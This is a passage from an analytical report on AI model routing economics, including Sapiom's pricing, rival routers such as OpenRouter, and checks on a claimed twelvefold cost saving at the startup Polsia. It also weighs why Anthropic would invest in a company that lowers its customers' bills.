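| GLM-5.3-Flash | $0.15 | $0.03 | $0.50 | $0.11 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | $0.30 | $0.006 | $1.20 | $0.08 |

(The last column assumes that caching works throughout and that every model needs the same number of calls and tokens, which favors the weaker ones.)

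Kimi's list price for input is a quarter of Fable's, but the run costs only 61% less because cached tokens cost 20 cents per million on both models. The big savings come from the small models at the bottom of the table. Even among these, the price of cached text matters more than the price of new input. New input costs half as much on Qwen3.8 Flash as on DeepSeek, but the run costs almost six times as much because Qwen has no discount for cached text.

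These prices also show how busy a host must keep its machines. If the $24 machine earned money only from output, it would cover its cost at 30% use with GLM-5.3, but at DeepSeek's $1.20 it would lose money even at full use. Hosts also charge for input, though, and a small model produces tokens much faster than a large one. Competition still leaves little room for waste, since Doubleword sells the same version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at half of Together AI's input and output prices.

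Makers of closed models have cut prices as well. Spheron's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pricing* (2026) reports that on 30 July, six days before Sapiom announced its round, OpenAI cut the prices of two cheaper models, Terra by 20% and Luna by 80%. Customers gain from such cuts whichever company makes them, but a host that has committed to its hardware for years still pays the same hourly cost when it has to lower its prices.

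By December 2026, the best open-weight models were some months behind the best closed ones. The site Tech Jacks Solutions reported in June that GLM-5.2 had scored 62.1% on SWE-bench Pro, a coding benchmark of real software problems, within seven points of Claude Opus 4.8. The makers of both models have since released newer ones. A gap of that size matters little when sorting support requests, but small differences in reliability grow over a long agent run.

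Zerbib told Albergotti that an expensive frontier model doesn't make sense in "95% of cases". He gave no data for the figure, and Albergotti notes that software developers, who buy the most tokens, still prefer the strongest models. OpenRouter's usage rankings give Zerbib some support. Axios' *Routing is coming for the frontier AI labs* (2026) reports that the five most popular models there in August were all open, and that none of Anthropic's was in the top ten. But OpenRouter attracts customers who want to shop around. A company that uses only Claude can buy directly from Anthropic, and that usage wouldn't appear in the rankings.

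### What hosting in the United States offers

Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek run their own paid services, but many American companies can't or won't send customer data to a Chinese provider. They can avoid doing so by using an open-weight model, since any host can run it. In the founder's letter, Sapiom promises that its hosted models run on dedicated GPUs in California, and that customers can set a policy to keep their requests on this "US-based processing path".

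That protects the data in the requests. It doesn't change the model, so any bias or security flaw in the published parameters remains.

US hosting is also easy to find elsewhere. GMI Cloud lists Together AI, Fireworks and DeepInfra as American hosts for GLM, and OpenRouter offers routing within the United States or the European Union, though not on its free plan. Sapiom mentions only its California data center. A customer that needs its data to stay in Europe would have to use other servers, and a customer that allows only the California machines has nowhere to send its calls if that data center fails.

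### Sapiom's prices

Sapiom bills for finished agents by the run. Sapiom's *simple pricing for every stage*, published at the time of the funding round, sets out three plans for agents hosted on Runtime:

| Plan | Monthly price | Included runs | Each extra run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | free | 10 a day (50 for accounts opened by 31 August 2026) | $1.00 |
| Startup | $200 | 2,000 a month | $0.50 |
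| Scale | by contract | by contract | volume pricing |

A new customer with steady use would save money by moving to the Startup plan once it passed about 500 runs a month. The plan's 2,000 runs cost 10 cents each if the customer uses them all, and each run after that costs 50 cents. The customer with 34,000 agents would pay about $510,000 a month at Startup prices if each agent ran once a day, so it presumably has a contract.

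Charging by the run makes short jobs expensive. Suppose the shop's agent handles 1,000 parcel complaints a day. On the Startup plan, 30,000 runs a month would cost $14,200, or 47 cents per complaint, while the three model calls in each run might cost a few cents in total. The shop would do better to host the agent itself and use only Router, which Sapiom meters by the request. For a long run, 50 cents could be a bargain, depending on how much model use the price includes.

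Sapiom doesn't say how much that is. Every run comes with some "Sapiom-hosted intelligence", which is probably the open-weight models in San Jose, and the Startup plan has a higher allowance than the free one. The founder's letter describes the free runs as including models and tools. But according to the pricing page, Sapiom also charges its published rates for an agent's calls to tools and models in production, so the customer pays for the run and for some of the calls made during it. The page doesn't make clear where the allowance ends and these charges begin.

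Sapiom charges 0.6 cents for a web search, against one cent at Anthropic and OpenAI, and one cent to extract the content of a web page. It competes on cost, but its pricing page lists model access only as "per token", without rates, so a customer can't compare its price for Kimi or DeepSeek with Together AI's before signing up.

Sapiom doesn't count automatic retries or its own platform's failures as extra runs, which removes one source of surprise bills. But the free plan allows spending rules only for the whole account. Rules for individual agents start with the Startup plan, so a team that wants to limit just its research agent to $10 a day would have to pay $200 a month.

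### The rival routers

OpenRouter is Sapiom's biggest competitor. When Goldman wrote about the router market on 9 August, Stripe was reportedly in talks to buy OpenRouter at a valuation of up to $10 billion. Stripe announced an agreement later that month, and Stripe Japan's *Stripe、OpenRouter の買収を完了* (2026) confirms that Stripe completed the purchase on 10 November.

Stripe didn't disclose how much it paid for OpenRouter. *Stripe buys AI model router OpenRouter, reportedly $7.5bn+* (Dina, 2026) cites reports of $7.5 billion and of more than $8 billion, while Constellation Research's *Stripe buys OpenRouter* cites a report of $7 billion. All of these figures are at least five times the $1.3 billion at which investors had valued OpenRouter a few months earlier.

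The table compares the main router companies' products. Tetrate's Agent Router Enterprise is a commercial product that uses Envoy, a free and open-source program for directing network traffic.

| Router | What it offers | How customers pay |
|---|---|---|
| Sapiom | Routing, its own hosted open-weight models, payments and agent hosting | By the request for Router, by the run for Runtime |
| OpenRouter | One account for more than 400 models from over 80 providers, with optional automatic routing | The provider's price, plus a fee of 5.5% or 8% when buying credit |
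| Not Diamond | Automatic choice of model and reasoning level at each step | Goldman gives no price |
| LiteLLM | Software for building and running a router on the customer's own systems | The open-source version is free, and customers pay their model providers |
| Amazon Bedrock and Microsoft Azure | Routing as part of a large cloud service | As part of the cloud bill |
| Agent Router Enterprise | A gateway that follows the customer's routing rules, including to its own GPUs | Customers pay Tetrate, and supply their own model accounts or hardware |

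These products solve different problems. Not Diamond, whose customers include large companies such as SAP, tries to predict which model an agent needs next from the request and the conversation so far. Tetrate's router looks up where to send each request based on the model name it contains. That gives a company control over its traffic, but the router won't send an easy request to a cheaper model unless someone writes a rule for it.

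Like Sapiom, OpenRouter advertises no markup on models. It passes on the providers' prices and charges a fee when customers buy credit. A company that buys $100,000 of credit a month would pay a fee of $5,500 on the Standard plan or $8,000 on the Business plan. If it used its own accounts with the model providers, the first $25,000 of use each month would be free of fees and the rest would incur a 5% fee, for a total of $3,750. These fees are small compared with the savings that good routers have achieved in tests, but a company that already knows which model it wants gets less in return for them.

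The cloud company DigitalOcean also sells models at their makers' published rates, according to its *Inference Pricing*. "No premium" is now a common offer in this market, and Sapiom's stands out only because Sapiom owns its servers.

### Whether routing is already a commodity

Albergotti raises the possibility that routing is already a commodity, meaning that customers see little difference between suppliers and choose mainly on price. Amazon and Microsoft bundle routing with their cloud services, open-source routers cost nothing, and one market tracker counts 80 active competitors. OpenRouter handles 25 trillion tokens a week and offers a product called Fusion, which combines cheap models to rival a frontier model.

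In a demonstration, the Axios reporter was using a DeepSeek model within 30 seconds through TrustedRouter, an open-source rival. Customers can also connect to Sapiom's Router quickly, but they can leave it quickly too.

Chris Clark of OpenRouter disagrees that the work is simple. He told Goldman that a router may look like a single connection to many models, but a company running one for paying customers has to watch thousands of model endpoints (the addresses where providers accept calls) and respond quickly when one fails or its specification changes. It also has to check what each provider does with data and how it has set up its GPUs. Clark expects the many companies that launched routers this summer to find it "a harder problem to get right than they anticipate".

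The test results mostly support Clark's claim, though he has an obvious interest in making it. Some routers halved the bill, while others cost more than using the best model for everything. Customers can't tell from a list of features which routers will save them money, and even a free router is expensive to use if it picks models badly.

Routing is hard to do well, but that doesn't make it profitable. At an average price of $1 per million tokens, 25 trillion tokens a week would cost $25 million, and a 5.5% fee would bring OpenRouter about $70 million a year. The true average could well be lower, since the most popular models are cheap. A buyer that paid around $8 billion was almost certainly paying for more than that income.

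Albergotti (2026), in *Stripe agrees to acquire OpenRouter for $8 billion*, argues that commoditization is "kind of the point" of the deal. Stripe can let OpenRouter earn little on each call and concentrate on customer relationships. Forrester, in *Stripe Is Acquiring OpenRouter To Control The AI Consumption Layer*, instead sees the benefit as influence over which model providers get the work. Stripe now serves both the sellers and the buyers of AI. It already handles payments for the model providers, and in January it bought Metronome, which does billing for companies that charge by usage.

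Both explanations are bad for Sapiom. Stripe, Amazon and Microsoft can afford to offer routing for free because they make money on something else. Stripe also sells cards with spending controls for agents, so it now competes with both halves of Sapiom's business, payments and cost. It also has far more customers than Sapiom.

Sapiom's best answer is probably to sell routing as one part of a larger service. David Ward, Salesforce's chief architect, told Goldman that cutting costs is only the first phase, and that routers will eventually help decide which data and tools an agent may use. Sapiom's mandates already do some of this. Albergotti thinks big companies will manage their own AI costs or hire consultants, while startups and smaller firms won't. They have less money to spend, but they are the most likely to want hosting, payments and routing on one bill.

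### Routing to avoid dependence on one provider

Some companies want a router even if it saves them no money. Florian Douetteau, chief executive of the AI platform Dataiku, told Goldman that restrictions on access to Anthropic's Fable model this summer made customers around the world reconsider relying on a single provider. He recalled a chief information officer at a Fortune 500 company who learned late on a Friday that a model behind a critical process might not be available on Monday.

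A router makes the switch faster because it already connects the company's software to other models. The company still has to test the replacement beforehand, since instructions written for one model may work badly with another. An open-weight model is the safest fallback. Its maker can stop updating it but can't take back copies that hosts have already downloaded, and if one host closes, others can run the same model.

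Customers then depend on the router, so its owner's interests matter. Stripe's announcement quotes OpenRouter's chief executive, Alex Atallah, as saying that developers need "a neutral layer" above the models. Constellation Research reports that OpenRouter has since said it will operate independently and route calls in the user's interest, even though its new owner does business with many of the model makers. Sapiom has an interest in filling its idle GPUs, and Amazon and Microsoft want customers to stay in their clouds. A company that wants to avoid such influence can run LiteLLM or another open-source router itself, but its own engineers then have to do the monitoring that Clark describes.

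## Checking the tenfold saving at Polsia

Zerbib's tenfold saving comes from a single customer, Polsia, a San Francisco startup whose AI agents build and run other people's businesses. A customer describes an idea, and the agents write the software, answer support requests, run advertisements and look for buyers. They work every night and email a summary in the morning. Polsia's founder, Ben Cera, is its only worker. (Fortune and The Wall Street Journal use the surname Broca. The company's name is "AI slop" spelled backwards, which he chose on purpose.)

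Polsia launched in December 2025 and grew quickly. Garfinkle (2026) reported in *The one-person unicorn* a revenue run rate of $4.5 million in March, and by late May Cera was putting it at $10 million. Chowdhry reports in *Polsia* that the company raised $30 million at a $250 million valuation.

A run rate is the last 30 days' revenue multiplied by 12. Using it means assuming that every month will be like the last one, which is generous for Polsia. In *Polsia*, a podcast interview from late May, Cera told Warner that about half of new customers left in the first month and about half of the rest in the second. The revenue figure is also Cera's own, and he declined to show his payment records on camera when Warner asked.

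### How the bill grew

Polsia charged about $50 a month. In GTMnow's *Inside the Company that Raised $30M at a $250M Valuation*, Cera said the price covered one task a night, at about $1 each, plus hosting for the customer's website and database. He planned to make his profit from a 20% share of customers' sales, but only one in ten of their companies had earned even a dollar.

The $1 estimate held when a programming task took 10 or 15 minutes. As customers' software grew more complicated, the agent began spending hours on bugs, mostly using Opus, then one of Anthropic's most expensive models. Cera told Warner that a task Polsia sold for about $1 could now cost it $30 to $50, though he told GTMnow $20 to $30. Polsia already sent some work to Anthropic's cheaper Sonnet and Haiku models, so its old bill did not come from running everything on Opus.

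Cera put the Anthropic bill at about $1 million a month, and at $1.5 million for the month before the interview. Zerbib's starting figure of $1.2 million is between the two. He told Albergotti that Sapiom cut the cost to about $100,000 a month. Cera confirmed the large bill and the move away from Anthropic, but neither interview includes the new total, so the $100,000 figure comes only from Zerbib.

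At $1.2 million a month, Polsia would have paid Anthropic $14.4 million a year, more than its projected revenue of $10 million. The new bill would be about 12% of revenue. Polsia has 10,000 paying customers, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by The Currency. By that count, the cost of models fell from $120 to $10 per customer per month, while each customer brought in about $83.

### How much of the work had to move

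Let f be the share of the old spending that moves to cheaper models, and let r be the cost of that work on the new models as a fraction of its old cost. If the agents do the same amount of work as before, then

new bill ÷ old bill = (1 − f) + f·r

A fall from $1.2 million to $100,000 is a twelvefold cut, so the right-hand side must equal 1/12. Even if the new models were free, Polsia would have to move to them the work that accounted for 91.7% of its spending.

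If Polsia moved 95% of its Anthropic usage to other models, it would still pay Anthropic $60,000 a month, leaving $40,000 for work that used to cost $1.14 million. The replacement models would have to be about 28 times cheaper. At the rental prices quoted earlier, $40,000 pays for one or two eight-GPU servers for a month.

But "about $100,000" is a round number, and the answer is sensitive to the exact amount. A tenfold cut would leave $120,000, which many people would also call about $100,000. In that case, with 95% of spending moved, the replacements would have to be only 19 times cheaper.

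| How much cheaper the new models are | Share of spending that must move for a twelvefold cut | Share that must move for a tenfold cut |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | impossible | 100% |
| 20 times | 96.5% | 94.7% |
| 50 times | 93.5% | 91.8% |
| 100 times | 92.6% | 90.9% |

Gergely writes in *The Pulse*, a column in the newsletter The Pragmatic Engineer, that a state-of-the-art model can easily cost 10 to 20 times as much as a cheap, average one. Zerbib's figures aren't possible with a 10-fold difference, and with a 20-fold difference they are possible only if Polsia moved nearly everything to cheaper models.

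Gergely reports a wider gap in a later issue of *The Pulse*, where a typical agent run on Claude Opus 5 costs about 100 times as much as one on DeepSeek. Cera used the same number in May, when he told GTMnow that renting GPUs with Sapiom had made the price "like 100 x less". I would not rely much on his figure, because he didn't specify what he was comparing and the interview's transcript is garbled, with his company's name appearing as "Porsche".

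The saving depends on which models replaced Claude. At the December prices in the previous section, the 50-call run costs 24 to 33 times as much on Claude Fable 5.2 as on the two cheapest open-weight models, but less than three times as much as on Kimi K3.1 Pro. If Polsia's agents still do the same work, a tenfold saving probably means that they do most of it on small models or that Polsia pays far less than the usual prices.

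### Cases are not dollars

Zerbib's remark that an expensive frontier model makes no sense in 95% of cases is about the share of cases, not the share of spending, so it may fit the calculation less well than it seems to. Suppose 95 of every 100 tasks cost $1 each, and the other five are hard programming tasks that cost $40 each. The five hard tasks account for $200 of the $295 total, so moving all 95 easy tasks to a free model would save only 32%.

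According to Cera, long programming tasks were the main reason for the bill. To cut it twelvefold, Polsia must have moved most of the hard work too, or found a way to do much less of it.

Matan Grinberg, Factory's chief executive, gave Gergely a more cautious estimate. He guessed that hosted open models perform well enough for around 60% of coding work, measured by spending on tokens. If Polsia had moved 60% of its spending to models that cost a twentieth as much, its bill would have fallen only to $516,000. Grinberg sells mainly to large companies, though, and their software is probably harder to work on than the first version of a small business's website.

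Cera thinks less capable models are enough for his customers. He told GTMnow that open models had caught up with Claude Opus 4.5, which came out shortly before Polsia's launch and persuaded him that agents could do this kind of work. He argued that his customers want to try out an idea and don't need a model that can solve open problems in mathematics.

A few other companies report savings or switches on this scale. In *Three forces are reshaping the AI cost structure*, Tunguz quotes the agent company Lindy, which moved all its traffic from Anthropic's models to DeepSeek v4. The other examples in the table come from Gergely's later column.

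| Company | What it did | Reported saving | Reported effect on quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polsia | Moved work from Anthropic to cheaper models | about 92% of the monthly bill | none published |
| Pinterest | Trained open models further on its own data | more than 92% per transaction, compared with closed models | better for its own uses |
| Lindy | Moved all traffic to DeepSeek v4 | "millions" of dollars | better on many core tasks |
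| AT&T | Used a router and gave easier work to open models | up to 56% on some tasks | 2% lower |
| Uber | Combined open models with caching, lower effort settings and shorter histories | 52% per session | no noticeable change |

These are all the companies' own figures. Pinterest's result shows that a saving as large as Polsia's is possible, but Pinterest trained its models for a few specific jobs, while Polsia's agents have to build whatever a customer thinks of. AT&T's and Uber's savings are closer to the 20% to 60% that good routers achieved in published tests.

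### Fewer tokens or fewer customers

Polsia could also have cut its bill by using fewer tokens. If its agents needed half as many, a tenfold price gap would be enough for a twelvefold cut, provided that 92.6% of the work moved. In May, Cera was already building ready-made modules for the login, checkout and admin pages that his agents had been writing from scratch for every customer. Sapiom also supplied Polsia with a new harness, the software that runs the model in a loop and gives it tools. With a better harness, an agent can finish a task in fewer steps.

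Losing customers would also shrink the bill. Cera said that his Twitter publicity stunts brought in big spikes of people who wanted to try the product. At the rates he gave Warner, three quarters of those people would be gone after two months. Some of the spring spending may therefore have disappeared without Sapiom's help.

Neither company has said how many tasks Polsia's agents completed before and after the change, so outsiders can't tell how much of the saving came from a lower cost per task and how much from completing fewer tasks.

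### The 75% figure

In a press release on the day of Semafor's article, Sapiom said one unnamed customer had cut its inference costs by 75% after moving its agents to Sapiom. A 75% cut from $1.2 million would leave $300,000, three times the figure Zerbib gave Albergotti.

The release may refer to another customer, but the two savings could also describe the same one, with the 75% measured from its spending before it joined Sapiom and the twelvefold cut measured from a later peak. In the founder's letter, Sapiom attributes the fall from $1.2 million to $100,000 to the customer with the unexplained $12,000 day. Spending $12,000 a day comes to about $360,000 a month, and a 75% cut would bring that to $90,000, close to the $100,000 in the letter.

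The figures would also be consistent if the work became 75% cheaper and Polsia's agents did two thirds less of it, since a quarter of a third is a twelfth. Both explanations are guesses, and the arithmetic could be a coincidence. The 75% figure is safer for a company estimating what Sapiom might save it, but it is still one customer's result.

The accounts also differ on whether Polsia's token use or its bill fell. Albergotti writes that Sapiom reduced Polsia's "token-consumption tenfold, to about $100,000 per month", which mixes a quantity of tokens with a sum of money. Zerbib's letter refers to the "monthly inference bill", and he almost certainly meant the same in the interview. A cheaper model can cut the bill without cutting the number of tokens. The Next Web also describes a smaller bill, but it says Sapiom cuts costs "sometimes by tenfold", which makes one reported case sound like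 several.

### An unusual customer

Polsia works much more closely with Sapiom than most customers could expect to. Cera gave Warner the interview from Sapiom's offices and called Sapiom the partner he works with most. He told GTMnow that he has a commercial agreement with four startups, under which he brings them traffic and they provide engineers who build what Polsia needs.

The $100,000 may therefore leave out a lot of skilled labor. Sapiom also had a good reason to give Polsia a low price, because a large saving at a well-known startup helps Sapiom attract customers and investors. Neither company has disclosed the terms.

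Polsia was already moving away from Anthropic by late May, more than two months before Sapiom announced Router, so Polsia's result is weak evidence of how much Router saves by itself.

### Whether the work got worse

Neither Polsia nor Sapiom appears to have published a comparison of the agents' work before and after the switch. Cera came closest to discussing it when Warner asked what paying customers complain about. "Sometimes it's bugs," he replied, and began to describe the transition from Anthropic, whose model he called perfect, but he turned to the size of the bill before finishing the thought. He may have been about to blame the switch for the bugs, but he also said that before it the agents had been writing tangled code that they later struggled to repair.

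Polsia should have the records to settle the question. Its AI handles refunds, credits and bug reports, so Cera could compare how often customers needed each before and after the switch. He could also check whether more than half of new customers now leave in their first month. But those records would miss some of the harm. In *Jedan zaposleni, 250 miliona dolara i problem koji tek dolazi*, a Serbian article about Polsia, Pavlov (2026) points to the people who receive the agents' emails and see their advertisements. Mistakes harm them too, and most of them aren't Polsia's customers.

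Polsia's decision to keep the cheaper models wouldn't prove that quality held up, because even a much worse agent could have been the better choice for the company. With monthly revenue of about $833,000 and a model bill of $1.2 million, Polsia was losing $367,000 a month before any other costs. After the cut in its model bill, it could lose half its revenue and still have about $317,000 a month left after paying for models.

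That calculation is different for a company whose own staff have to fix the errors. One founder quoted in WNYC's *American AI is expensive. Some startups are turning to cheap Chinese models* said that saving a few dollars on a cheaper model isn't worth "two or three more weeks fixing its mistakes".

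## Why Anthropic would fund lower AI bills

The money Polsia saved had been going to Anthropic, one of Sapiom's investors. The Next Web calls this "the awkward part" of the deal. Anthropic doesn't appear to have explained the investment publicly, so any account of its motives, including Zerbib's, is inference.

Anthropic joined the seed round in February, when Sapiom was selling payments and access to tools. The investment made sense for Anthropic because an agent that can buy a web search or send a text message can finish more jobs, and more jobs use more tokens. By August, Sapiom was selling a way to lower model bills. It thanked Anthropic that month for "continued backing", which may or may not mean that Anthropic invested more money.

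Neither company has disclosed the size of the stake, but it must be tiny by Anthropic's standards. Sapiom's investors have put in about $50 million in total. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports quarterly revenue of $17 billion, or $50 million every six and a half hours. Anthropic raised another $81.3 billion when it went public in November, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

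Sidley and Sapiom both list Anthropic and the venture firm Menlo Ventures separately, which suggests that Anthropic bought its stake directly rather than through the Anthology Fund. Anthropic and Menlo launched that fund in 2024 to back startups that use Anthropic's technology. Anthropic describes it as a $100 million initiative "financed by Menlo", and according to an article carried by CryptoRank, Menlo is the only investor and Anthropic has no share in the fund's economics. A stake bought through the fund would therefore belong to Menlo.

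Menlo may still have used Anthology for its part of the round. The fund backs seed-stage AI founders and startups with a strategic partnership with Anthropic (Das, 2025, *Q3 2025 Anthology Fund Update*), but nothing public appears to connect it to Sapiom.

### Zerbib's argument

Zerbib told Albergotti that lower costs help the makers of frontier models in the long run. If agents are cheap, companies will build more of them, and some of the extra work will need the most powerful models. He expects "trillions of agents" in the economy within three years, which would be more than 100 for every person alive.

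Suppose a customer sends all its work to Anthropic and then moves most of it to cheaper models. Let k be the share of its usage that Anthropic keeps, p Anthropic's new price as a fraction of the old one, and g the growth in the customer's total usage. Anthropic's revenue from that customer holds steady when

k · p · g = 1

If Anthropic keeps 5% of the usage, in line with Zerbib's remark about 95% of cases, and its prices don't change, total usage must grow twentyfold for its revenue to stay the same.

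| Share of usage Anthropic keeps | Growth needed at unchanged prices | Growth needed if Anthropic's prices fall 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20-fold | 50-fold |
| 10% | 10-fold | 25-fold |
| 25% | 4-fold | 10-fold |
| 50% | 2-fold | 5-fold |

(A 60% fall is about what happened to the input cost of the cached 50-call run on Anthropic's top model between August and November.)

Growth that would have happened without the router doesn't make up for the revenue Anthropic loses to it. If a customer's usage would have tripled anyway, it would have to grow sixtyfold with the router for Anthropic to earn as much. Cordle's *Token Bloat, Valuation Trap* cites a Goldman Sachs forecast that token use worldwide will grow 24-fold by 2030. A customer whose usage grew at that pace would pass twentyfold only near 2030, and much of that growth would probably have come without Sapiom.

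The same reasoning supports Zerbib when a customer couldn't have kept paying Anthropic. Polsia's Anthropic bill exceeded its revenue, so Anthropic would probably have lost most of that income even without Sapiom. A router that keeps such a customer in business costs Anthropic little and might bring it some work later.

The hardest 5% of cases can also account for far more than 5% of spending. In the earlier example, the five programming tasks accounted for $200 of the $295 total. If Anthropic kept only those, 48% growth in usage would replace the lost revenue. But Polsia's usage would have to grow at least twelvefold, because at most $100,000 of its $1.2 million monthly bill can still be going to Anthropic.

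Zerbib's forecast also has a problem, because he expects the biggest growth to come from agents that do simple tasks, which need a frontier model least. If he is right about that, Anthropic's share of usage will shrink as total usage grows.

### How much demand responds to price

Whether cheaper agents lead to enough extra work depends on the price elasticity of demand, which is the percentage change in the amount people buy divided by the percentage change in price. (Economists usually drop the minus sign.) For large price changes, a convenient form with a constant elasticity E is

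new usage ÷ old usage = (old price ÷ new price)^E

The table shows what a tenfold price cut would do.

| Elasticity | Usage, compared with before | Total spending, compared with before |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.2 times | 0.32 times |
| 1.0 | 10 times | the same |
| 1.3 | 20 times | 2 times |
| 1.5 | 32 times | 3.2 times |

At an elasticity above 1, a price cut raises total spending. Anthropic would need a higher elasticity than that because it would get only part of the spending. If Sapiom cut a customer's average cost per task tenfold and Anthropic kept 5% of the usage, the elasticity would have to be about 1.3 for Anthropic to earn as much as before. The customer would then pay twice its old bill, half of it to Anthropic. With the 75% saving in Sapiom's press release and the same 5% share, the elasticity would have to be about 2.2, and a customer that came to Sapiom to save money would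 pay five times its old bill.

People who expect usage to make up for falling prices often cite the Jevons paradox, named after a 19th-century economist who argued that more efficient steam engines made Britain burn more coal. Cordle calls the paradox "a management narrative, not a law." That seems fair, since it occurs only when demand responds strongly enough to lower prices. Even then, Anthropic earns nothing from tokens processed by DeepSeek.

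At Coinbase, whose venture arm also backs Sapiom, usage grew too slowly to keep its AI spending from falling. According to Tunguz, Coinbase chief executive Brian Armstrong said the company had cut that spending nearly in half while its token use grew. It did this with routing, caching and better default models, and its engineers could still choose any model they wanted.

Tunguz doesn't say how much token use grew. If it doubled while spending halved, the cost per token fell by three quarters, which implies an elasticity of 0.5. Any other amount of growth would also give an elasticity below 1, because total spending fell. But this is one company over probably a short period, and its managers were trying to control spending. Cheaper tokens may increase use more over several years, as companies find new uses for agents.

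Anthropic's own sales are better news for Zerbib. Its third-quarter revenue was about 12 times its level a year earlier, even though cheap open-weight models were widely available. Nolan reports that price cuts and discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Without them, revenue would have grown by about 52% instead of 47%.

Those figures don't measure elasticity either. The lost $600 million amounts to an average price cut of only about 3%, which can't explain so much growth. Better models and new customers probably explain most of it. Anthropic's large cut in the price of cache reads came on 1 September, so it affected only the last month of the quarter.

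Growth had been much faster in the second quarter, at 144%. Routing may have contributed to the slowdown, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, points to a period when Anthropic's models were weaker relative to its rivals', including customers' dislike of several versions of Opus and the strength of OpenAI's Astra. He expected growth to pick up in the fourth quarter.

Some business customers see more danger for Anthropic. In Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026), Matt Rogers, chief executive of Mill, calls the risk of businesses switching to cheaper models "existential and, frankly, escalating". Anthropic is more exposed than most of its rivals because it depends heavily on business customers. In *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, Kahn (2026) reports that about 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026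 came from businesses that pay by use. Many contracts let these businesses cut usage or leave with little or no notice.

### A small bet, or a way to learn

The simplest explanation is that Anthropic made a small investment in a payments startup that later changed its pitch. This fits the dates, though Anthropic may have expected the change, since Sapiom already offered more than 400 AI models in February. Shares in a private startup are hard to sell, so keeping them is weak evidence of what Anthropic thinks of routing.

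A stake in Sapiom would be a poor hedge against routing. Suppose Anthropic owned 2% of Sapiom, and another company bought Sapiom for $8 billion, roughly what Stripe reportedly agreed to pay for OpenRouter. Anthropic would receive $160 million, which is less than one day of its third-quarter revenue.

Anthropic may instead have wanted to learn how agents spend money. In February, SiliconANGLE suggested that Anthropic and OpenAI might start simplifying billing for tools themselves. A small investment would have been a cheap way for Anthropic to follow a market it might enter.

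Sapiom's records could now be even more useful to Anthropic. When a customer moves work away from Claude, Anthropic can see the usage fall, but it can't see which model replaced Claude or whether the work got worse. Sapiom's customers can see which model handled each call. But startups usually send investors financial reports, which wouldn't normally include this detail, and Sapiom hasn't said it shares such data with investors. Its customers would have good reason to object if it did.

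### Scarce computing capacity

Anthropic might also be happy to lose easy work if it were short of computing capacity. A chip being used to sort parcel complaints can't run a harder, more valuable job for a customer or help train the next model.

Anthropic does seem to have been short of capacity in the third quarter. It spent $5 billion on computing power under short-term deals, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). The filing that Nolan quotes says these deals cost "significantly more" than its multi-year contracts. Anthropic attributed its operating loss mainly to them. Giving up some easy work could have reduced how much computing power it had to buy this way.

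But easy work may be quite profitable. By Kahn's figures, Anthropic took in $16.28 billion in the first half of the year and spent $2.4 billion serving customers' tokens, or about 15 cents per dollar of sales. Losing those sales makes sense only if Anthropic has a better use for the computing capacity. Research could be that use, since Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for it in the same period.

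Anthropic's behavior doesn't fit this motive very well. A company that wanted less routine work could raise its prices, yet Anthropic cut them in September and again in November. Kahn also reports that the company has been offering discounts to businesses that sign multi-year contracts with a minimum spend. A customer that has promised Anthropic $1 million a month saves nothing by using a router to cut its usage to $100,000.

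Anthropic will also have far more capacity to pay for in the future. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed on 26 October before selling shares to the public, led to press estimates of up to $750 billion in commitments. The first amendment, on 2 November, raised the total to $895.4 billion, and an amendment on 10 November raised it to $900.9 billion. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) gives the schedule for the latest total, most of which is for computing:

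| Period | Commitments |
|---|---|
| 12 months from 30 September 2026 | $70.7 billion |
| From then to the end of 2030 | about $381 billion |
| 2031 to 2045 | about $449 billion |

(The last two figures follow from the $451.6 billion that Anthropic expects to incur before the end of 2030, assuming that this includes the first year.)

The total excludes a further $150 billion to $175 billion of estimated computing payments, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). Four quarters of revenue at the third quarter's level would bring in about $68 billion, slightly less than the first year's commitments. Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, so it isn't about to run out of money, but it needs its revenue to keep growing.

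Under some of the agreements, Anthropic may have to pay for capacity it doesn't use. If demand falls short, it will face the same problem as Sapiom with its GPUs in San Jose, and even simple, low-priced work will be worth having. Scarcity could therefore explain why Anthropic would tolerate routing in 2026, but it would be a poor reason to hold a stake for many years.

The scarcity could last. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said at a conference in December 2025 that the company plans its capacity around a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile of its forecasts. If those forecasts are sound, demand should exceed the plan about nine times out of ten. Anthropic would then often have more work than it could handle, and losing the least valuable part of that work would do it little harm.

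### Whether Anthropic can influence Router

There is no public evidence that Anthropic has any say in how Router chooses models. The new board seat went to Dragonfly, and Sapiom hasn't announced one for Anthropic. Sapiom's published criteria for choosing a model don't mention investors. Polsia's bill is the best evidence that Anthropic doesn't control routing, because if it did, it would hardly have let Sapiom take away more than $1 million a month of its revenue.

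Sapiom also has investors with competing interests. Alphabet owns both Gradient and Google, whose Gemini models compete with Anthropic's for the same calls. Menlo has invested in Anthropic, so it gains when Anthropic sells more.

Any favoritism toward Claude would probably occur on tasks that need a frontier model, because customers would notice on their bills if Router sent easy tasks to Claude. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra have the same list prices for ordinary input and output, so a small change in Router's quality estimates could determine which one Router chooses. A customer could check for favoritism by sending its hardest tasks to both models directly and comparing the results with Router's recorded choices.
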